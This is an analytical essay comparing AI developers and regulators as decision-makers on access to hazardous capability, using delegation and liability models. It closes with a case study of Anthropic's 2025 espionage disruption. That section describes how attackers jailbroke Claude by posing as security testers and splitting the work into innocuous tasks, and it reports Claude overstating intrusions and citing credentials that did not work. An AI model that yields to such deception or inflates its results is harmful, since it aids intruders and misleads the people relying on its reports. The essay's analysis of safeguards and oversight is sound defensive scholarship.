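# Developers and Regulators as Responders to AI Misuse: Who Should Decide Access to Hazardous Capability

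## The question, and how to compare two imperfect institutions

Misuse of an AI model means using it to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, running a fraud or planning a shooting. Two kinds of institution can respond. The developer is the company that builds the model and runs the service through which people use it. An agency is a public body with legal or technical responsibility for a hazard, such as a drug regulator or a government institute that tests AI. Developers make most decisions about who may use a hazardous capability, under rules they wrote themselves. In 2026 governments took part in some of these decisions.

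Deciding who should have access is difficult because the same capability can be used to protect or to harm. A model that finds flaws in a water utility's control software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and both may type much the same request. Someone has to tell the two apart, often within hours and with little evidence beyond the conversation. Should the developer's safety staff or a public agency make that judgment?

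Legal scholars have written more about the form of AI rules than about who should apply them. Huq (2026), in *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, divides the subject into "what", "who" and "how", and judges the "how" the best understood. Huq's "who" covers levels of government from local to transnational. Including developers widens the choice to private companies, which become candidates for a job that looks much like regulation.

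### From detection to correction

The developer is usually the first who could notice the intruder's request, because the conversation runs on its servers. It relies on safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and outputs and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one type of violation. The intruder may respond with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as posing as the utility's own contractor or splitting the job into pieces that look harmless individually. To catch work that has been split up, Anthropic summarizes separate exchanges and examines the summaries together. An agency sees none of these exchanges, and may hear of the attack from the utility once the intruder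 is already inside.

The next step is judgment by the trust-and-safety team, the developer's staff who detect misuse, investigate it and restrict users. They must decide whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the danger is grave enough to tell the police, two questions that are easy to confuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers considered both questions in June 2025 after an automated system flagged an account. The company banned the account but did not refer the user to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold. Eight months later the user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had both set the threshold and applied it, but an outsider could do either. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for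 a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent panel of experts for the doubtful ones.

The developer also controls restriction. Anthropic can steer a model's answer by adding instructions mid-conversation, stop the answer altogether, or warn the user and close the account. An agency can't do these things directly and must order or persuade the developer to do them. But a developer can only restrict access to its own models. A banned user may open a new account or move to a competitor's model, and only the state can search a house or make an arrest.

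The developer then decides whom to notify, and it notifies in bulk where the judgment is nearly mechanical. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Software produced 12,614 of them by matching uploaded images against a database of known ones. No such database exists for threats of violence, and the numbers are far smaller. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Users also have an interest in notice, because they cannot contest a restriction they do not know about. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request on national security grounds, but only after a public backlash, according to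 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

The last point of comparison is correction. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form, and the company's trust-and-safety staff, called the Safeguards team, reviews the case. So the department that imposed the ban also hears the appeal. Courts can review such decisions from outside, but they are slow.

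### Accounts and models

An account-level decision concerns one user or group of users, such as a ban or a report to the police. A model-level decision concerns whether to withhold a whole model, limit it to selected users or withdraw it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 involved this kind of decision. The better decision-maker may differ between the two levels, partly because of volume. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and received 398,000 appeals, about 2,200 a day. No existing agency could rule on cases at that rate, even for one company. Model-level decisions come up a few times a year at each developer, and some allow weeks for testing.

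The money at stake also differs. Banning a user costs the developer a subscription at most, while withdrawing a model can cost it the revenue from its main product. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to influence decisions about models far more, which is a reason to involve an outsider in them. But the distinction between accounts and models is only a rough guide to what an agency could handle. Referrals to the police are account-level decisions, and OpenAI made 200 in a quarter, or about two a day. An outside panel could read all of them, though also reviewing the cases the company chose not to refer would add to its work.

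### Choosing among failures

Developers and regulators both make mistakes, so listing one side's mistakes does little to show which should decide access. Comparative institutional analysis, a method from law and economics, starts from the premise that the alternatives are all imperfect. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, credits the economist Ronald Coase with giving the method its first useful measure, transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, striking a bargain and enforcing it. Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" dealt with nuisances such as smoke. If bargaining were free, the smoker and the neighbours would reach the arrangement most valuable to them jointly, whoever held the legal right. When thousands of people breathe the smoke, bargaining is impractical. One firm might instead buy all the activities concerned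 and decide the matter internally, the government might regulate, or everyone might put up with the smoke.

Coase argued that each of these has costs. A government can command what a firm would have to buy, but officials are fallible, answer to political pressure and face no competition, and their general rules cover some cases they do not fit. He still saw a place for regulation, and thought it most promising where a nuisance affects a great many people. AI misuse also affects many people, and the intruder's future victims cannot bargain with the developer because they do not yet know who they are.

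In 1969 another economist, Harold Demsetz, named the most common error in such comparisons. People who take what he called the "nirvana approach" compare an existing institution with an ideal and condemn it for falling short. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another, and he listed three fallacies that the nirvana approach invites: supposing that the grass is greener elsewhere, expecting a free lunch, and counting on people to be other than they are. All three appear in arguments over AI. People commit the first when they read of a developer's blunder and conclude that an agency should take over. They commit the second when they want every dangerous user caught and no innocent one banned, and the third when they propose a scheme that works only if engineers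 ignore revenue or officials ignore ministers.

The rule is hard to follow. Cole points out that Demsetz had broken it two years earlier, in an article on property rights where he counted the costs of regulating a commons but never estimated the costs of dividing it into private plots.

Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, turned the idea into a general method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He argued that one institution's failure does not justify choosing another until someone has examined the alternative under the same conditions. *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Poiares Maduro and colleagues, 2014) explains that this comparison is needed because institutions tend to get worse together. Large numbers and complexity strain markets, courts and legislatures alike. The choice depends on how quickly each deteriorates, so an institution that works badly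 may still be the best available.

Influence follows a similar pattern. In Komesar's example of an unsafe product, the manufacturer has a great deal at stake and learns how to influence the market, the regulator and the courts, while each customer has too little at stake to master any of them. An AI developer is in a similar position to the manufacturer. Handing the decision to an agency does not remove the developer's influence, because the developer will send lawyers and engineers to the agency, where future victims will have no representatives.

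Cole also describes how Komesar applied the method to a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who wanted courts to compensate many more owners whose property loses value through regulation. Komesar argued that to hear all those claims, the judiciary would have to grow so large that its basic character would change. Property owners themselves might be better off with the faulty legislatures they already had. An agency that took over every ban at a large AI developer would face the same difficulty.

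One objection to this method is that it favours whoever already holds the power. Any reform has unknown drawbacks, and opponents can always imagine more of them while the developer goes on deciding who gets access. Part of the reply is that Coase's list of options includes doing nothing, and its drawbacks count like those of any other arrangement. The rest of the reply has to come from evidence. Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, calls the method "empty" unless someone studies how actual institutions behave in particular settings, which a sceptic who only imagines an agency's failures has not done.

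The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Someone may hold that a company should not decide these matters, however well it decides, because the public cannot vote it out. Komesar's framework can take fair representation as the goal instead of efficiency, which leaves open whether the agency represents the people affected any better than the company does. That reply seems right, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the public has a right to make the decision, and neither could any comparison of how often each institution errs.

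### Four tests and two errors

The comparison should apply the same measures to developers and regulators. One is response time, the time from the start of misuse to effective action. It includes delays in detecting, deciding and acting, which should be considered separately because an institution can be quick at one and slow at another. A developer that bans an account within an hour of noticing misuse has still responded slowly if the misuse began months earlier.

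Expertise covers knowledge of what a model can do and knowledge of the hazard itself, and one institution seldom has both. Anthropic works with government bodies when it tests whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, which suggests that the company does not consider its own staff's expertise sufficient. Experts also need records, without which they are guessing. The developer has the conversations, while the state may have a criminal record, an intelligence file or a complaint from a victim, and neither routinely sees what the other has.

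The remaining test concerns incentives. Capture occurs when a decision-maker steadily comes to favour the interests of a firm, an industry or a political patron over the public's. Incentives can also distort decisions without capture. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the Tumbler Ridge case, notes the paradox that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may bear heavier legal responsibility than one that never looked. This would give developers a reason to look less.

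A decision-maker can make two kinds of error. Missed misuse means leaving access open to someone who does harm with it, and wrongful restriction means cutting off legitimate users or an acceptably safe model. With the same staff and information, a stricter threshold reduces missed misuse but increases wrongful restriction, so a fair comparison has to count both. Wrongful restriction is harder to see, because a missed attacker leaves victims, while a water utility engineer who loses access for a week is unlikely to make the news.

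Anthropic's figures partly measure wrongful restriction. The company overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, roughly a tenth of the appeals it received. It received only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and many people with a good case may never have filed, so the true number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000. The published data are not enough to determine that number. The reversal rate among appeals cannot be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because people who appeal are likely to have better cases than those who do not, and some of the banned accounts may be fakes with no one to appeal.

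### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about developers' responses comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies from seven areas of harm, all involving activity the company disrupted. The company says it chose notable cases over typical ones. Such a report is good evidence of what Anthropic does once it catches someone, but almost no evidence of how many people it misses. Totals have a similar weakness. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and bans later rose nearly eightfold from that figure. More misuse, more users or stricter detection could each explain the rise. OpenAI published its figure of 200 referrals without a baseline, as Rijo noted, and plans regular reports only from early 2027.

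The failures become public in other ways. The public learned of the Tumbler Ridge account from press reports published after the attack, such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Lawsuits may reveal more, because the plaintiffs want the chat records and OpenAI's internal documents on the decision. 정 recounts that victims and families filed seven suits against the company in April 2026, students and school staff filed thirty more in September, and the province of British Columbia sued separately.

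Agencies leave more public records than AI developers do, because legislators question them, auditors inspect them and courts publish judgments on their decisions. Drug and financial regulators have decades of such records, while AI developers have a few years of mostly voluntary disclosure. A longer list of known failures by agencies is therefore weak evidence that they fail more often.

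## When to leave a decision to the party that knows more

A developer usually knows more than an agency about a case of misuse, but it also has more money at stake. Economists call the choice between them a delegation problem. A company's headquarters faces the same problem when it lets a local manager decide how much to invest, knowing that the manager understands the market better but is too fond of big projects. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) counts regulators who leave compliance decisions to firms among the examples. With a simple model that measures bias and ignorance on the same scale, one can calculate how much bias is worth tolerating to get better information.

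### Bias, uncertainty and delay

Suppose that each case has a right level of restriction, s, between 0 (leave access fully open) and 1 (cut it off). For the engineer at the water utility s is close to 0, and for the intruder it is close to 1. The decision-maker cannot see s and has to choose a level, a. The loss is the square of the gap between them:

loss = (a − s)²

Being too strict does as much harm as being too lax by the same amount. Doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples the harm.

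Part of the gap comes from bias, b, which is how far the decision-maker would miss the right level even with full knowledge. A developer that loses revenue whenever it restricts someone might aim 0.2 too low every time. The rest is honest error, e, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low and averages zero. Its variance, v, measures the uncertainty that remains after the decision-maker has studied the evidence. The expected loss is then

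average of (b + e)² = b² + 2b × (average of e) + (average of e²) = b² + v

The middle term disappears because e averages zero. Squaring removes the sign of b, so only its size matters. If the developer's b² + v is lower than the agency's, the developer should decide. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same squared loss and fixed bias, and traces this set-up to work by Bengt Holmström in 1980.

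Some invented numbers show how easily the answer can change. The developer starts with a bias of 0.2 and little uncertainty (v = 0.01), while the agency has no bias but knows much less (v = 0.08).

| | Developer's loss | Agency's loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0² + 0.08 = 0.08 | Developer |
| Developer's bias rises to 0.3 | 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.08 | Agency |
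| Delay also has a cost | 0.10 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.105 | 0.08 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.13 | Developer |

The last row goes beyond the standard model and is only an illustration. It adds a penalty of h = 0.005 per day for a delay of t days, making the total b² + v + ht. The developer takes one day and the agency takes ten.

The developer loses its initial advantage once its bias exceeds about 0.26, the square root of 0.07. In the last row, the agency would regain the decision if it could act in under five days or cut its uncertainty by about a third. A fast emergency procedure may therefore help an agency as much as better experts.

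Banning an account loses the developer little revenue, and each day of waiting gives the intruder more time, so b is small and h is large. Withholding a new model puts far more revenue at risk, so b is larger, but nobody can misuse a model before its release. Waiting then harms legitimate users and the developer, so the case for letting the agency decide is stronger than it is for account bans.

### The trouble with asking for advice

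As a compromise, the agency could keep the decision and ask the developer what it knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the party with the power to decide. *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* (Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort, 2025) explains that much of the information is lost when the informed party slants its advice, the listener corrects for the slant, and the informed party allows for the correction.

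In a standard textbook case, the agency wants the level of restriction to equal s, and the developer wants it to be 0.2 lower. The developer knows s exactly, while the agency knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the agency believed precise reports, the developer would understate s by 0.2 each time. If the agency added 0.2 back, the developer would understate s further. The agency can therefore believe only a vague report, and with this much bias the developer can credibly convey only whether s is above or below 0.9. If the report is "below", the agency picks 0.45, the middle of that range, and if it is "above", the agency picks 0.95. The line has to be at 0.9 because a developer facing s = 0.9 wants 0.7, which is halfway between the agency's two responses, so it gains nothing by lying.

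The agency's average loss is then about 0.061. Without any advice, it would choose 0.5 and lose about 0.083 on average. If it let the developer decide, it would lose only 0.2², or 0.04. With a bias of 0.3, the developer can no longer say anything credible, and the agency would lose 0.09 by letting it decide, which is more than the 0.083 it would lose by choosing 0.5 without advice.

Dessein found that a party that delegates a decision but keeps a veto is typically worse off for keeping it, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Bouvard and colleagues explain that the informed party expects the veto and begins to distort its choices again. This is awkward for governments, because a veto over the developer's choice looks like a natural safeguard.

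These results apply only partly to AI because they assume that the agency cannot check what it is told. An agency that can read the chat records or test a model itself does not have to take the developer's word, and the better it can check, the weaker the argument for handing over the decision. The results also assume a choice along a scale. If the choice is only whether to release a model, an uninformed agency that follows the developer's recommendation reaches the same decisions as one that hands over the power to decide, so it loses nothing by keeping that power.

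### Who really decides

An agency with the legal power to decide may not be the one that decides in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which projects are good. The superior picks the project she prefers if she has learned enough, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes for fear of choosing something worse.

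Suppose an agency has formal authority over every case but understands only one in ten, while the developer understands nine in ten. The agency makes its own choice in 10% of cases. In 81% (0.9 × 0.9), the agency is uninformed, the developer is informed, and the developer's proposal goes through. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to propose anything.

Overload and urgency both weaken a superior's review of proposals. A superior with too many subordinates has little time to study each proposal, and Aghion and Tirole show that superiors check less carefully when they have less time to decide. An agency that had to approve tens of thousands of bans a day would in practice approve the developer's list with little review.

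The agency could remedy this by investigating more, but it might then overrule the developer more often. The more often a superior overrules a subordinate, the less reason the subordinate has to gather information. Subordinates may also withhold what they know if their aims differ enough from the superior's, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. If an agency regularly reversed a developer's decisions, the developer's investigators might look less hard for misuse, and its lawyers might advise them to write less down. The agency's v therefore depends partly on how it uses its power, and this effect is missing from the simple formula.

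An uninformed agency can still demand evidence, however. In the main model, the superior approves by default because the subordinate's favourite project is assumed to do the superior no harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where some projects would be harmful and the evidence can be verified. The superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate discloses evidence that rules out the harmful projects. Similarly, an agency that could not judge an AI model itself could refuse to allow its release until the developer produced test results that outside experts could check.

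Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards, but doing so is so burdensome that the superior intervenes only when the stakes are large. This seems to suit urgent bans, where the developer can act within hours and a later reviewer can restore the account. It suits the release of a model less well because, although a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, no one can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are already on other people's computers.

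### Making the developer pay

So far b has been a fixed trait of the decision-maker. It need not be, because the law can change how much of the harm a developer has to pay for. As an illustration, suppose that raising restriction by one unit costs the developer r in lost revenue, and that it bears a share k of the public's loss. It then chooses a to make

k(a − s)² + ra

as small as possible, and the answer is a = s − r/(2k). The bias is r/(2k), so halving the developer's share of the harm doubles its bias. With r = 0.1, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm has a bias of 0.2, and one that bears a sixth has a bias of 0.3. That difference is enough to move the decision from the developer to the agency in the first two rows of the table.

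Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, leaves the decision with the developer and raises k. Regulation takes some of the decision away from the developer. The legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between them in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983).

The case for liability is stronger where private parties understand their own risks better than the authority does. Developers know more about their users and models, and governments know more about some of the hazards, so this consideration supports liability for some kinds of misuse and regulation for others.

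The choice also depends on whether the party could pay for the harm in full. A company can lose no more than it owns. If its model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could exceed the company's entire value, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make the company careful enough. This favours regulation for the worst harms, but not for ordinary fraud, where a large developer could easily pay the damages.

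Some wrongdoers also avoid being sued because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. The water utility's customers might never find out that the intruder had used a model, let alone which one, since the developer holds the conversations. The families in Tumbler Ridge were able to sue partly because journalists had reported that OpenAI had flagged the account. The case for regulation is stronger where victims are less likely to learn such facts.

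The last consideration is administrative cost. Courts spend money only when someone is harmed and sues, while a regulator also has to spend money on cases that would have ended well anyway. This makes liability much cheaper than regulation for millions of account bans, but the difference hardly matters for a few model releases a year.

Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should be regulated directly in important respects, while liability should control ordinary accidents. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that regulation falls short because regulators lack knowledge, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is therefore usually better than using either alone. For AI, this suggests setting direct rules for the few decisions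 that could lead to catastrophe and leaving the rest to liability.

### Developers as gatekeepers

An AI developer is a gatekeeper, a private party that can prevent others' wrongdoing by refusing them a service they need. Most liability theory is about parties who do the harm themselves, such as polluters and careless drivers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to stop it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He gave four conditions for relying on gatekeepers.

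One condition is that the misconduct is serious and ordinary penalties cannot deter it. This holds for a foreign intruder whom no domestic court will ever try, but less clearly for a teenager making abusive images, whom the police can find. Another is that gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop the misconduct. Developers have some, since their reputations would suffer if someone used their model to poison a town's water, but unpublicized misuse by paying customers does them little damage.

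Gatekeepers must also be able to stop misconduct reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or what alternatives they have. AI developers meet this condition least well. An intruder banned by one developer can switch to a competitor or run a model with public weights on a private computer. A developer is therefore a good gatekeeper only for capabilities that its rivals lack, and that lead may last only a few months after it releases a new model. Imposing a duty on all developers would help, but it would not stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

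The final condition is that legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Automated classifiers can scan conversations cheaply, but reading the flagged ones costs more. Legitimate users are also harmed when the threat of liability leads the developer to refuse anything that looks risky.

A lighter duty might avoid some of that overreaction. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on the rules against money laundering, under which gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to regulators but would not have to do anything more to stop their clients. This duty would add to existing liability, not replace it. Under a similar duty for AI, a developer would report what it saw, and an agency would decide what it meant. But a developer worried about penalties might report nearly everything, leaving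 the agency hardly better informed than before.

Gatekeeping also gives companies a kind of public power. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo describes how regulators make large firms police the businesses they deal with, requiring them to inspect those businesses and punish violations. He warns that a badly designed scheme creates broad authority without accountability. A user who loses an account because a developer feared a fine may never learn that this was the reason.

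### Capture and its commercial counterpart

The worked example optimistically assumed that the agency had no bias. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm can gain a great deal from the state's power to keep out competitors, while the public, like the customers in Komesar's example, is poorly placed to resist. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can supply both. On this view, a large AI developer might welcome an expensive licensing scheme because small rivals could not afford to comply. An industry can also capture an agency for the opposite purpose, persuading it to leave the industry alone.

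Several features of AI make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulator, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise look for people who have it, and those people work, or used to work, for the companies being regulated.

If any influence by an interest group counts as capture, every successful lobbying campaign is an example. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), asked for stricter proof. Someone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about.

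This standard matters because ignorance and capture can look identical from outside. An agency that approves every model a developer submits may have been captured, may not know enough to object, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole, or may be right to approve them all. In the formula, capture raises b and ignorance raises v. Hiring better engineers reduces v but could increase b if they come from the industry and hope to return to it. Banning such moves could reduce b but increase v.

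Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. In the second row of the table, the agency could develop a bias of up to about 0.14 and still do better than the developer. Evidence that an agency favours industry is therefore not by itself a reason to leave the decision with industry. Pressure from a minister should be counted as a source of bias too, and it can make the agency too strict as easily as too lax.

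The corresponding influences on a developer are revenue, rivalry and reputation. Revenue gives it an incentive to keep customers and release models early. Rivalry strengthens that incentive, because a company that restricts a useful capability may lose users to a competitor that does not. Developers could promise one another to be equally strict, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the leading AI companies does not bind them.

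The effect of reputation is less predictable. It can make a developer careful, especially about misuse that would make the news. Before a scandal, it may discourage staff from documenting a problem they would later have to explain, and afterward it may push the company to ban too many people. So the developer's b can change sign within weeks, although it is constant in the model.

### Where the formula misleads

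Using the formula requires an estimate of the developer's bias, which nobody can observe directly. A lax decision may reflect a wish for revenue or an honest misreading of the evidence, and the company has little reason to say which. He and colleagues offer one way to proceed, by studying someone who does not know how often different circumstances will arise and wants to keep the largest possible loss as low as possible. If that person must choose one fixed rule, the largest possible loss is b² from handing over the decision to a party with bias b, and 1/4 from fixing the action in advance at the midpoint of the scale. Full delegation is therefore best for a bias of up to 1/2, and no delegation is best for a larger bias.

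The same authors extend their analysis to a bias of unknown size and find that one should plan for the largest bias that seems possible. In the worked example, this would mean assuming a bias of 0.3 for any developer whose bias might be anywhere up to 0.3. The agency would then decide, at a loss of 0.08. If the developer's bias was really 0.2, leaving the decision to the developer would have produced a loss of only 0.05. A trustworthy developer could therefore gain more freedom through better disclosure, by showing that its bias is small.

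He and colleagues also find that a rule with some randomness does better than any rule without it. With a bias of 1/2, a lottery between a fixed action and a range of permitted actions lowers the worst loss from 1/4 to 3/16. A legislature seems unlikely to decide by lottery how much freedom a developer gets, but it could more easily borrow another feature of their best rule, which sets a default, forbids small departures from it, and allows larger ones. A biased party would take a small step in its favoured direction whether or not the facts justified it, but would take a large one only when the case was strong. For an AI model, the default might be access for a few vetted users, with wide release as the next permitted step.

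A more serious difficulty is that the developer does not bear most of the harm, and its share shrinks as the harm grows. It can fully compensate the victim of a small fraud but could pay for only a fraction of the damage from an epidemic. The bias, r/(2k), grows as this share shrinks, so a single b estimated from everyday cases will be too low for the most harmful ones. A developer with an excellent record on fraud could still be a poor judge of whether to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

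Rare catastrophes also make observed averages misleading. Suppose that a developer's loss is 0.05 in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000, and 1,000 in the remaining one. Its true average loss is about 0.15, well above the agency's 0.08 in the example. But someone who examined 5,000 of its decisions would have a 61% chance of seeing no catastrophe and concluding that the developer was the better choice. An agency with a spotless record may also have been lucky. For such dangers, near misses and deliberate tests of how an institution responds are more informative than its average performance.

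## Anthropic and the 2025 espionage campaign: a developer acts alone

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It found the activity on its own servers, judged for itself what they were doing, and closed their accounts without needing anyone's permission. Anthropic gave governments information, but nothing in its report suggests that they directed the response.

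The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

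The hackers wrote software that gave Claude small technical jobs and combined the results. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from scanning a network to breaking into it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

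### Two weeks, ten days, two months

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. The public heard about the campaign two months after the detection.

The report does not give a start date for the misuse, so readers cannot tell how long detection took. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to Congress on 17 December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity" (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The misuse may have started earlier, because the hackers needed time to open accounts, build their software and get Claude to cooperate, and an attack that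 Anthropic never identified would not count as confirmed.

Anthropic therefore took up to two weeks to detect the campaign after the first known attack, and possibly longer after the first misuse. The time it took to decide is harder to separate from the time it took to act. Graham said that an automated alert led to an immediate human investigation, and Anthropic then banned accounts one by one over ten days. It has not said when it made the first or last ban, how many accounts it banned, or when it notified each victim. If the hackers entered a victim's network on the first day and Anthropic notified that victim on the last, they could have been inside for more than three weeks.

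For a victim whose network the hackers had already entered, being notified mattered more than the account ban, which stopped the hackers from using Claude but did not remove them from the network. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams once it had the information it wanted.

Two weeks is also long compared with the speed of the attack. In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. Even at the slower speeds, two weeks was enough for more than thirty such break-ins and thefts in a row, and the group worked on several targets at once. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, considered the detection fast for such a complex case but stressed that the attackers had continuous access in the meantime.

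At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden the origin of their traffic, split the attack into pieces that looked harmless, and deceived the model about its purpose. Magaziner thought that any request for help finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule might have caught the group sooner, but it would also flag every engineer who checks their own system. Its value would depend on whether a flag leads to a quick human review or an automatic ban.

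### From an automated flag to a ban

Anthropic has a dedicated team for cases like this one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into detecting, investigating, attributing and disrupting misuse, strengthening safeguards, and sharing what the team has learned.

Anthropic looks for misuse with software, including classifiers and YARA rules, which search for patterns typical of known malicious code. Some cases start with a tip instead. A warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya, and researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

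Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. In the espionage case, the hackers had spread the work over many accounts, so banning only the one that triggered the alert would have left the rest running. The investigators used Claude itself to analyse the large amount of data.

Anthropic also tried to establish who was responsible. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the evidence for China included the network the hackers used to hide, their choice of targets and their hours, which followed the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. This evidence is circumstantial, though Anthropic expressed high confidence in its conclusion. The company could ban the hackers without identifying them, since breaking into networks violates its rules whoever does it, but a government considering sanctions or a diplomatic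 protest would need to know who they were.

After the bans, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It sent partners technical indicators, such as traces they could search for. These partners included rival AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. Its arrangements with government seem to have been less settled. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between AI companies and the government. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked which division of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for its work with the company, Graham could not name one and offered to follow up.

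Anthropic had little commercial reason to hold back in this case, since banning foreign spies cost it little and was unlikely to upset other customers. The case is good evidence that a developer can investigate and act quickly when its own interests match the public's, but weak evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw a profitable model if that were the right response.

### What Anthropic could see

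A victim might have noticed scans and strange logins on its own network, but would have had no reason to connect them with attacks on some thirty other organizations. Anthropic could read the prompts, including the cover story about security testing, and compare accounts over several days. According to its report, it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Anthropic knew much less about the victims' networks, which it saw mainly through Claude's reports. Some of the successes in those reports never happened. Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed the handful of real intrusions. A victim could check its systems for signs of entry, so contacting victims early would help the investigation as well as the defence.

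The company also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. The same people might have run another part of the operation on a competitor's model, and Anthropic would not have known unless the competitor looked. And it could not search classified intelligence to learn whether a government was already tracking the group.

Even this limited view depended on the hackers choosing an American model. In his written testimony, Graham argued that a Chinese model of equal ability would remove the advantage, and that "we simply won't see the attacks coming". Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers would predict this weakness.

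### Doubts about the evidence

Cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the company's account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Outsiders have little to check it against because Anthropic's report names no victims and contains no internet addresses or file signatures that another security team could search for. The company did share such indicators privately.

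Anthropic bases its estimate of 80 to 90% on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. In a shorter public summary, it overstated the pace as thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The SANS Institute still used the wrong figure when it discussed the hearing.

The corrected pace is too fast for someone typing, so software must have been sending the requests. The pace is weaker evidence of Claude's share of the work, which depends on how that share is measured. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for up to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Measured by time, Claude did nearly all of the work. But the break-in would not have happened without the person's approval, and by that measure the attack was much less autonomous than the percentage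 suggests.

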